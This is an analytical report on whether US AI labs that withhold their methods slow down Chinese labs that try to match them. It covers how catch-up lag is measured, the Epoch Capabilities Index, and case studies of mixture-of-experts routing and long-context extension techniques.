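# Do withheld AI techniques take Chinese labs longer to match than published ones?

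## How disclosure and catch-up time are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies design new neural networks and develop new ways to train them and cheaper ways to run them. US developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published some of these advances in full, outlined others, and in some cases shown only what the finished system can do. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), have matched many of these advances after a delay. It is an open question whether the delay is longer when the original developer withholds its method.

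The question matters because secrecy places burdens on a lab. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded that protection against the most capable adversaries would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A lab that merely stops publishing faces a smaller burden, but it still loses the corrections and improvements that outsiders would have supplied. Secrecy benefits the lab only to the extent that it delays rivals.

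### The effect of withholding a method

The *catch-up lag* of an advance is the time from the originator's advance to the first Chinese system that meets a stated *matching threshold*. The threshold is the test a follower must pass to count as having caught up, for instance an equal score on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). The effect of withholding a method is then a difference between two lags:

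effect = lag of the technique when withheld − lag of the same technique if published

Suppose Chinese labs took ten months to match a secret technique but would have taken seven if its originator had published a paper, since they would still have had to write the code, gather data and train a model. Secrecy then gained the originator three months. Only the ten months can be observed, because the originator did not publish at the time. Publishing later doesn't solve this, because by then rivals have seen the results and started work. Any estimate of the seven months has to be based on other techniques that were published, and those may have been easier, cheaper or older. Such a difference between published and withheld techniques is a *confound* if it also affects the lag.

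tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, raise a similar difficulty about whole countries. They want to know how large the US–China gap would be if US companies slowed down, and the observed gap does not answer that. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another model). Most of those channels work whether or not a lab publishes a paper. A lab that withholds one has closed a single route among several.

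### Four levels of disclosure, and access to outputs

*Method disclosure* is how much the originator revealed about how the advance works. A method is *open* if the originator published it with code or weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). It is *described* if the publication has enough detail for others to rebuild the method but no code or weights. It is *sketched* if the originator named the main components without enough detail to rebuild the method, and *unexplained* if the originator showed the capability but withheld the method. The border between described and sketched depends partly on the reader, since an experienced team can fill gaps that would stop a new one.

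*Output access* means that outsiders can use a system and collect what it produces. It is separate from how much the maker discloses about the method. OpenAI explained almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, but customers could use the model from the start. OpenAI outlined the method behind Sora, its video generator, but offered no way to use it for months. A rival with access can compare its own system with the original, look for clues to the method, and distil the original by training a model on its outputs.

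The table places the seven cases on both scales, at the main announcement unless an entry gives a later change.

| Case | Method disclosure | Output access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts (a network that uses only some of its parts for each word) | Described in 2017, later open | Yes, once Google released weights |
| Long context: methods for extending how much text a model can take in | Open or described | Mostly, through downloadable models |
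| Long context: Google's million-token Gemini 1.5 | Unexplained | Limited preview, then general |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model | Described | Yes, by application at first |
| GPT-4, its 2023 successor | Unexplained | Yes |
| o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering | Sketched | Yes, with the raw reasoning hidden |
| Sora | Sketched | None until December 2024 |
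| AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | Open from July 2021 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, its 2024 successor | Described, code later | Through a web server, with limits |
| Systems that reached medal standard in olympiad mathematics | Sketched or unexplained | None at announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted 2026 model | Unexplained | Selected organisations only |

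### What rivals can infer from the product

A lab can reveal much about a method without publishing anything on it. The RAND study defines an "algorithmic insight" as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. It describes insights partly by their observability, meaning whether outsiders can detect them from the system's behaviour or other external signals. The study's examples range from a subtle training trick that leaves no outward sign to the idea of a reasoning model, which outsiders easily noticed and reverse-engineered. Insights such as a network's architecture fall in between, because a competitor may partly work them out from benchmark results, outputs or response speed.

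Even when a developer discloses no details about a system, rivals learn from it that something can be done. This *demonstration effect* lets them put people on a line of work without first asking whether it will succeed. The label "unexplained" therefore understates how much rivals know about an observable advance.

Observability also limits which cases anyone can study. If a US lab has a training trick that leaves no outward trace, outsiders don't know there is anything to match and can't date the start of the lag. All seven cases concern advances that the public could see. Secrecy may well work better for invisible tricks, but comparisons of this kind would not detect this.

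Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND pair observability with *shelf life*, which is how long an insight stays valuable to its holder. Shelf life can end in two ways. Another party may discover the same thing independently, which is close to what a catch-up lag measures when nothing leaks. Or the field may move on, so that the technique no longer matters by the time anyone matches it and the lag has no clear end point. They estimate that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. They found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

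A lab that learns a technique still needs computing power, data and engineers to build a system with it, so a lag includes building time as well as discovery time. A fixed performance threshold also gets easier to reach every year. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, according to figures the RAND study cites. A follower can therefore match an old score through general progress, without learning the technique that first produced it.

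### When the clock starts and stops

Catch-up time can be measured from any of three dates. The *internal date* is when the originator first had the advance, the *demonstration date* is when the originator first showed it publicly, and the *access date* is when outsiders could first use it. In an invented example, a US lab gets a new technique working in January, shows the results in April and opens the system to customers in July. The following January, a Chinese lab releases a system with the same benchmark score. The lag is twelve months from the internal date, nine from the demonstration date and six from the access date.

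The originator was alone with the capability for twelve months. Rivals matched it nine months after learning it was possible and six months after they could study it directly. Counting a withheld technique from its internal date and a published one from the date of its paper would make secrecy appear to add months that come only from the different starting points.

Internal dates are mostly unknown, so in practice only the other two can be used. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. According to its system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests, employees were using the model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) still counted from April, because the other models' internal dates are unknown and the February version may not have been the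 one Anthropic later tested. The end date is also uncertain, because a Chinese lab may hold a finished model for a while before releasing it. scaling01 suspects that US labs spend longer on safety testing before release, which could add a month to their real lead.

The gap can also be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader scored 100 a year ago and scores 120 today, and the follower has just reached 100. The backward gap is twelve months. The forward gap is also twelve months if the follower gains 20 points a year, but twenty-four months if it gains only 10. The backward gap can be calculated from past records, but the forward gap requires a forecast. The catch-up lag of a single advance is a forward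 gap measured after the follower has matched the advance. If no match has appeared yet, the case is *censored*, meaning the lag is known only to be at least as long as the time elapsed so far.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the seven-month baseline

For a single technique, the threshold can be one test. Comparing whole countries over several years requires a common scale, because the tests keep changing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all of history, since each benchmark suits models of a particular era. Every leading model of 2026 may get a nearly perfect score on a test that separated the models of 2023.

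The scale in widest use for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It borrows from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions. Every model gets one number for its capability. Every benchmark gets two: a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point. The predicted score is

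score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

so a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult gets one half, and the prediction approaches 0 or 1 as the two numbers move apart. A computer then searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the scores on record. Two models need not have taken the same tests to be comparable, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count, though somebody still decides which benchmarks go in.

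Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That month Epoch moved to a Bayesian version of the calculation, which shifted scores by about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new version gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, so the threshold for matching a model could now be a probability instead of a simple comparison of scores.

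Epoch AI used this index to measure the backward-looking gap between the two countries. For each day, it took the best Chinese model then available and found the last date on which the best US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap was the wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. The gap grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and drops when a stronger Chinese model comes out, so an average over all days will tend to exceed an estimate made in the week of a big Chinese launch.

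OpenAI's second reasoning model, o3, shows how much the measurement rules matter, because Epoch's tables include both of its public dates. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and opened it to developers on 16 April 2025. In the May 2026 tables, o3 scores 147.3. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 146.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scores 148.2. If o3's lead is counted from developer access and ends when a Chinese model comes within one point, it lasted at most seven and a half months. If the lead is counted from the announcement and ends only when a Chinese model scores higher, it may have lasted 13 months.

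The seven-month average is a useful but limited yardstick for single techniques. It measures how far Chinese labs usually lag behind US models, not how long they take to match published methods. Because the leading US models since 2023 have been closed, the average already includes any delay caused by secrecy, along with any caused by a shortage of computing power. If Chinese labs took about seven months to match a withheld technique, that matches their usual lag, so the lag alone doesn't show that withholding the technique caused any delay beyond the usual.

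### Why current estimates disagree

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail US ones range from a few weeks to most of a year, sometimes for the same model. The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In its own tests, CAISI found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

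Both results can be right for the tests they are based on. In CAISI's own runs, DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics competitions and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. It fell well behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 46% against Opus's 63% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test built by CAISI. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but cannot easily do so for questions they have never seen. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before it had results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure. However, it gave equal weight to five domains, including cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 was weak, so different weights would give a different number of months.

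Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, varied even more. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Each range comes from comparing K3 with the US models scoring just below and just above it, since no US model had exactly its score. Fitting straight lines through each country's best models instead gave 6.1 months on the ECI.

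scaling01 also projected an even longer future lag, with Chinese models reaching the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% band ran from about nine to 14 months. One analyst writing about one Chinese model could therefore defend any figure from five weeks to 11 months. Commentators were similarly divided. Flanders-China, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice and guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

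Even on the same scale, the measured gap depends on the threshold for matching. In a separate analysis covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, with the best closed ones. This is nearly a US–China comparison, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed. The average gap was four months if an open model counted as level whenever the closed model was not significantly better, and six months if the open model had to score higher. The gap in scores was eight points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months, which is closer to the six-month figure.

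Some skills lag more than others. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model on 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the strongest US models did so in an average of 20 tasks. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI based only on cyber tests and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, was at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

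Many headlines give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage difference in performance, which doesn't show how many months behind the Chinese models are. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the leading US and Chinese models 2.7% apart. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. Converting such a figure to months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising. On a test where both models score near the maximum, a small difference can correspond to a long lag.

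The amount of progress made in a month also varies. thezvi conceded that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, but added that "the months are denser now". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 160 on the index when it launched in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so the frontier advanced as much in five months as it would have in a year on the trend since late 2024. A seven-month lag at the end of 2026 therefore leaves a follower much further behind in capability than a seven-month lag did in 2024.

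## Mixture-of-experts: a design published years before it was widely used

Google researchers published a full description of the modern form of mixture-of-experts in January 2017, but most leading language models in both the United States and China did not use it until about 2023. Secrecy cannot explain a delay that long, so the case shows how slowly a published technique can spread.

### How the routing works

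A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token, so a model with twice the parameters needs about twice the computation. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward parts, called *experts*, and runs only a few for each token.

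A small router makes the choice. It multiplies x, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a learned matrix W, which yields one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one. The chosen experts then run, and the layer sums their outputs in proportion to the weights:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), where g(x) = softmax(TopK(x · W))

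Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top k. If the two best scores are 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

Without a correction, the router tends to settle on a few favourites. Those experts get more training, improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the others sit idle. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, countered this with extra penalties in the training objective. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler one:

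penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives expert i, and α is a small constant, which they set to 0.01. With eight experts and an even spread, the penalty equals α. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 8α. Training reduces the penalty, which spreads the tokens more evenly across the experts.

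Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, illustrates the saving. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts and runs two of the eight for each token, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024). Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters.

| Part of Mixtral | Total parameters | Used for each token |
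|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 × 8 × 176 million = 45.1 billion | 32 × 2 × 176 million = 11.3 billion |
| Attention | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Input and output vocabulary | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Sum | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

The name "8x7B" suggests 56 billion parameters, but the total is 47 billion because the experts in each layer share one attention part. The routers add only about a million parameters. Each token takes about as much computation as it would in a 13-billion-parameter model, but all 47 billion parameters have to be in memory. The design therefore suits a company that serves many requests at once better than someone running a model on one machine.

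The word "expert" is a little misleading. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. The routing seemed to depend more on syntax than on topic. For instance, indentation in computer code went to the same experts.

### What each publication gave a follower

The general idea of mixture-of-experts goes back to the early 1990s. The 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues added the routing formula, the balancing penalties and a way to spread experts over many chips. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. On a standard test of predicting text, the large model that needed the least computation beat the best published result with 6% of the computation, when both had made the same number of passes through the data. They ran these tests on clusters of 16 to 32 graphics processors (GPUs) of a kind that any lab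 could buy, so a lab trying to match the work could get the hardware as well as the mathematics. However, the experts were inside an older type of network, because the Transformer had not yet been published.

In June 2020, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described Google's first very large mixture-of-experts Transformer, a 600-billion-parameter model for translating 100 languages into English. The paper gives the routing procedure line by line, including a cap on how many tokens each expert accepts. A token skips the layer if both its experts are full. Training took four days on 2,048 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, or 22 core-years. The team's best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took 235 core-years and translated less well. That comparison gave other labs a strong reason to try the design.

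In January 2021 Fedus and colleagues simplified the design further. Their Switch Transformer sent each token to a single expert, despite the 2017 paper's conjecture that this would not work, and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. They reported that it trained up to seven times faster than Google's dense T5 models with the same computing resources, and they published the adjustments that kept training stable, such as doing the router's arithmetic at higher precision. The 2022 journal version links to code and all the trained models.

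In March 2021, *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) reported that the only system able to train mixture-of-experts models at scale depended on Google's chips and software and was not public. By the definitions used for method disclosure, the technique was described but not yet open. The group, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote its own system for ordinary GPUs and released the code. Developers could use it to convert an existing dense model to mixture-of-experts with two lines of code.

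Mixtral added nothing new to the routing. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) says it was important because it showed that a conventional mixture-of-experts design could work for a general-purpose model from initial training to deployment, with weights that others could reproduce and build on. Jiang and colleagues measured it at 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, against 69.9% for Meta's dense Llama 2 70B and 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Mistral let anyone use the weights commercially and helped adapt a popular open program to run them, but did not publish the training data.

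### Chinese models in 2021: matching the size

Alibaba was the first Chinese company to build a very large mixture-of-experts model. *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021), presented in March 2021, describes a model of text and images with 1,024 experts and 100 billion parameters. Google's software needed TPUs, so Alibaba's team rebuilt the method for GPUs with an in-house system. GShard had come out nine months earlier, and Switch Transformer two months earlier.

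The team soon went beyond copying Google's design. In May 2021, *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reported training a trillion-parameter version on 480 GPUs and testing several of Google's choices. The tests measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On image captions, perplexity was 9.97 with a balancing penalty and 9.72 without it, so an even load did not improve quality in their setting. Using two experts per token instead of one lowered perplexity from 9.72 to 8.77, which was evidence against Switch Transformer's single-expert routing. In October, *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported training a ten-trillion-parameter model in about ten days on 512 GPUs. The team saved memory by first training one set of weights shared by all layers, then letting each layer's weights change separately.

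BAAI unveiled WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, on 1 June 2021. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that it had broken the record of 1.6 trillion set by Switch Transformer. If matching means reaching the same parameter count, BAAI matched Switch Transformer five months after the January paper.

Parameter count is a poor threshold, though. WuDao 2.0 was a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters extended with 480 experts, according to *GLM-130B*, a project page from Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which helped build the model. The group conceded that mixture-of-experts models perform worse than dense ones of the same scale. Jie Tang, who led the work, said in an interview for Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) that extra parameters from experts did not guarantee better performance.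 He also said that FastMoE still did not support load balancing, four years after Shazeer and colleagues had published a method for it. Alibaba compared its trillion-parameter models with its own earlier or similar ones, which cannot show that they were as good as Google's.

In December 2021, the Tsinghua group set out to build an accurate rival to GPT-3 and chose a dense design. The resulting model, GLM-130B, scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU in July 2022.

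### Chinese models in 2024: matching the quality

DeepSeek made the design competitive and also changed it. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, January 2024) argued that a layer with only eight or 16 experts wastes capacity, because each expert has to handle too many unrelated things and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

Their first change was to split each expert into, say, four smaller ones and run four times as many for each token, which leaves the computation unchanged. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations, while one that picks eight of 64 has more than 4.4 billion. The second change was to set aside a few *shared experts* that run for every token, so that the others don't need to store common knowledge. Dai and colleagues credited the prototype of this idea to a US paper, Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), which accompanied an open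 training system.

The DeepSeekMoE paper compared its layer with GShard's in small models that had the same data, total parameters and active parameters. DeepSeekMoE answered 16.6% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 10.2% for the GShard design. GShard needed experts one and a half times as large to reach about the same overall quality. This is good evidence for the new layer, since little else differed between the models. Another test is less convincing. Switching off the shared expert in a trained model made its predictions much worse, but removing any component that a model has learned to rely on will hurt its performance.

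The full-sized DeepSeekMoE had 16.4 billion parameters and used 2.8 billion per token. With about 40% of the computation, it performed about as well as Llama 2 7B, a dense model that Meta had released in July 2023, and DeepSeek's own dense 7B model, which had been trained on the same two trillion tokens as DeepSeekMoE. It scored higher than DeepSeek 7B on TriviaQA (64.8% to 59.7%) but lower on MMLU (45.0% to 48.2%). DeepSeek released the weights, and the model could run on a single GPU.

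Other Chinese developers took up the changes quickly. Alibaba released its first Qwen mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, in March 2024 and said it matched dense models with seven billion parameters. Its successor that summer had 57 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) cites Dai and colleagues for the small experts and describes a shortcut for making them, which is to copy the feed-forward parts of a finished dense model and then randomly reset half the parameters in each expert so that the copies differ.

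DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, brought the design to the level of the best open models. It had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion per token. DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 78.5%, compared with 77.6% for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and 78.9% for Meta's dense Llama 3 70B, both released about a month earlier. With DeepSeek-V3, the company moved well beyond the published designs it had started from. V3 had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion per token, according to Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?*. This was under 6% of the model, compared with 28% in the first Mixtral.

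### A lag of one month or seven years

How long Chinese labs took to match mixture-of-experts depends almost entirely on which dates are used. The table gives the lag from three starting points to three Chinese models, each with its own threshold for catching up.

| Start of the clock | M6, March 2021: first very large Chinese model of this type | DeepSeekMoE, January 2024: comparable to Llama 2 7B with 40% of the computation | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: higher MMLU score than Mixtral 8x7B |
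|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, January 2017 | 50 months | 84 months | 88 months |
| First large Transformer version (GShard), June 2020 | 9 months | 43 months | 47 months |
| First strong open model (Mixtral 8x7B), December 2023 | Chinese model came first | 1 month | 5 months |

DeepSeek was working from Google's publications and took three and a half years, counting from when those appeared, so the one-month figure does not mean that it copied Mixtral in a month. Dai and colleagues tested their layer against the designs in the GShard and Switch Transformer papers, and they ran a series of small experiments before training on two trillion tokens. They could hardly have done all that in the weeks after Mixtral's release.

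US labs were just as slow. OpenAI built GPT-3 as a dense model in 2020, and Meta did the same with Llama 2 in 2023. Microsoft used mixture-of-experts for a ten-billion-parameter translation model, but Google, which had invented the modern version, first said that a flagship Gemini model used it in February 2024, with Gemini 1.5. Fedus and colleagues said adoption was slow because dense models kept improving as they grew and suited existing chips and software, while sparse models were complicated, hard to train and slowed by traffic between chips.

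Google's own results also gave rivals little reason to hurry. A version of Switch Transformer with 395 billion parameters scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the dense T5 with 11 billion scored 89.3. The comparison was not quite fair because the larger model was trained on only about half as much text, but Fedus and colleagues acknowledged that gains in text prediction had not brought equally large gains on such tasks. They also found that the model's training was sometimes unstable.

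For most of the seven years, therefore, hardly anyone in either country had a mixture-of-experts model worth matching. Alibaba's nine months from GShard to M6 is a better measure of how long it took to rebuild the published method, although this counts only model size. The five months from Mixtral 8x7B to DeepSeek-V2 measure how long it took to reach competitive quality, but they also reflect DeepSeek's data, computing power and other design changes. Mixtral may also be too late a starting point. If reports that GPT-4 used mixture-of-experts are right, a US lab had a strong model of this type by March 2023, and the gap becomes 14 months.

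## Long context: published extension methods and unexplained million-token models

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Between 2023 and 2025, the longest windows grew from a few thousand tokens to a million. Researchers had published ways to reach about 100,000 tokens before Chinese labs got there, but Google showed a million-token model in February 2024 without explaining how it built it. Long context therefore allows a closer comparison than mixture-of-experts did, because the same capability has both a published and an unexplained stage.

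### Why long texts are difficult

Attention compares every token with every other token, so a text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons. A million-token text is 125 times as long as one of 8,000 tokens and takes 15,625 times as many comparisons. At that length, attention can take up more than 90% of the processing time, according to *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes Alibaba's million-token models. Memory is also a problem. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the intermediate results of a single feed-forward layer filled 71 gigabytes, most of a large GPU's memory.

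The other difficulty is word order. Attention alone doesn't account for it, so the model needs a way to encode each token's position. Most current models use *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which arranges the numbers representing a token in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This makes the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest pairs never complete a full turn in training.

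A model trained on 2,048 tokens was not trained on the angles for a distance of 3,000, and its attention scores there can be very wrong. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) at Meta found that the perplexity of the company's LLaMA model on books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096.

### Position interpolation, YaRN and Ring Attention

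Chen and colleagues solved the problem by squeezing the positions. If L is the trained length and L′ the desired one, the token at position m gets the new position

m′ = m × L / L′

Extending the context from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 means dividing every position by 16. Token 32,000 moves to position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are one-sixteenth of a step apart. RoPE accepts fractional positions, so the model only has to interpolate between angles it was trained on.

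The squeezed model needs a little more training to adapt to the finer spacing. After 1,000 steps, its perplexity was 6.77 at 32,768 tokens, better than the original model's at 2,048. Without squeezing the positions, 10,000 steps of training on longer texts extended the usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Squeezing harmed performance on short texts. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1% to 64.7%. A blogger known as kaiokendev published the same idea shortly before Meta did, so people outside large labs were evidently able to come up with it.

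Dividing every position by 16 also slows the fastest pair to a sixteenth of a radian per token, which makes neighbouring words hard to tell apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, September 2023) reduced this damage by leaving the fast pairs alone, squeezing the slow ones fully and using a mixture of the two for those in between. It also sharpens attention slightly, so that irrelevant words in a long text receive less weight. The team extended Llama 2 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 with 600 training steps, and released the code. By then Alibaba's Qwen-7B already used a related technique first published in a Reddit post, so a Chinese lab had adopted a public method of this kind within about three months of Meta's paper.

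Neither method deals with memory, which *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel) addressed in October 2023. Its method cuts a text into blocks, one for each chip, and connects the chips in a ring. Each chip works on its own block while sending the next chip its block's data, which other tokens need. Once the data has gone round the ring, every block has had access to every other. The memory needed on each chip depends on the size of a block, so twice as many chips can hold twice as much text. On 32 GPUs, the longest text on which the team could train a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 128,000 tokens to about four million.

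Ring Attention gives the same result as ordinary attention and still needs n² comparisons. It also doesn't explain how to train a model to use so much text. But its code was public four months before Google's announcement, so the million-token stage was never entirely secret.

### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

Anthropic was the first of the large US labs to offer a very long context window. On 11 May 2023 it extended Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 English words, according to Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023). Customers could use it immediately, so the demonstration date and the access date are the same. Anthropic did not disclose its method. Meta's paper came out the next month and gave rivals a method they could use, whether or not it was the one Anthropic had used.

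On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave a limited group of developers and business customers a private preview with a context window of a million tokens, up from 32,000 in Gemini 1.0. In *Our next-generation model* (Google, 2024), Pichai and Hassabis reported that the model found a hidden piece of text 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens, and that Google had tested ten million tokens internally. They said mixture-of-experts made the model more efficient, but credited the longer window only to "a series of machine learning innovations".

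The next day Google published interviews with the team in *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024). The team had planned for 128,000 tokens, then moved to 512,000, one million and ten million as one breakthrough led to another. The full million-token window was still computationally intensive, and ten million came close to the thermal limit of Google's chips. Rivals thus learned that windows this long were possible but took a lot of compute.

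### Chinese models in late 2023

Moonshot AI launched its chatbot Kimi in October 2023, on the 9th according to zsjunai's *Moonshot Kimi*, a page on a personal website. Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters. A token usually covers 1.5 to 2 Chinese characters, according to Moonshot AI's developer guide *moonshot-v1-128k* (2024), so Kimi's limit was between 100,000 and 133,000 tokens. That is consistent with the 128,000-token limit of the longest model in the guide. Kimi had therefore matched Claude's 100,000-token window five months after Anthropic announced it.

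Baichuan, another Beijing start-up, announced Baichuan2-192K on 30 October 2023. Huanqiu's *百川智能发布Baichuan2-192K大模型* reported that the model's window of 192,000 tokens held about 350,000 characters, 4.4 times as many as Claude 2's. Claude 2's window was 100,000 tokens, more than half as long, but it held only about 80,000 characters because Claude split Chinese text into smaller pieces. Characters are the fairer unit for a customer with a Chinese contract to read, but tokens are better for comparing techniques because computation and position encoding depend on them.

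Baichuan at first offered the model only to selected partners in fields such as law and finance. Anthropic reached 200,000 tokens three weeks later (*Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). The Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B-200K, an open-weight model with a 200,000-token window, in late 2023. Chinese labs had therefore caught up in advertised context length by the end of the year.

### A million tokens: one early trial and two documented models

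Pandaily's *Moonshot AI's Kimi Supports 2 Million Characters Input* reported that Moonshot announced on 18 March 2024 that Kimi could handle two million characters. That is 1.0 to 1.3 million tokens. The announcement came 32 days after Google's. Like Google, Moonshot limited access at first. BTW Media's *AI Moonshot states breakthrough in expanded Chinese character* described a test for invited users.

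Moonshot was probably working on longer windows before Google's announcement, since a month is too short to develop them from nothing. It is also unclear what the trial version was. Moonshot AI's *User Manual*, which covers later models, gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for the model behind the Kimi assistant, so the two-million-character version evidently did not become the standard one.

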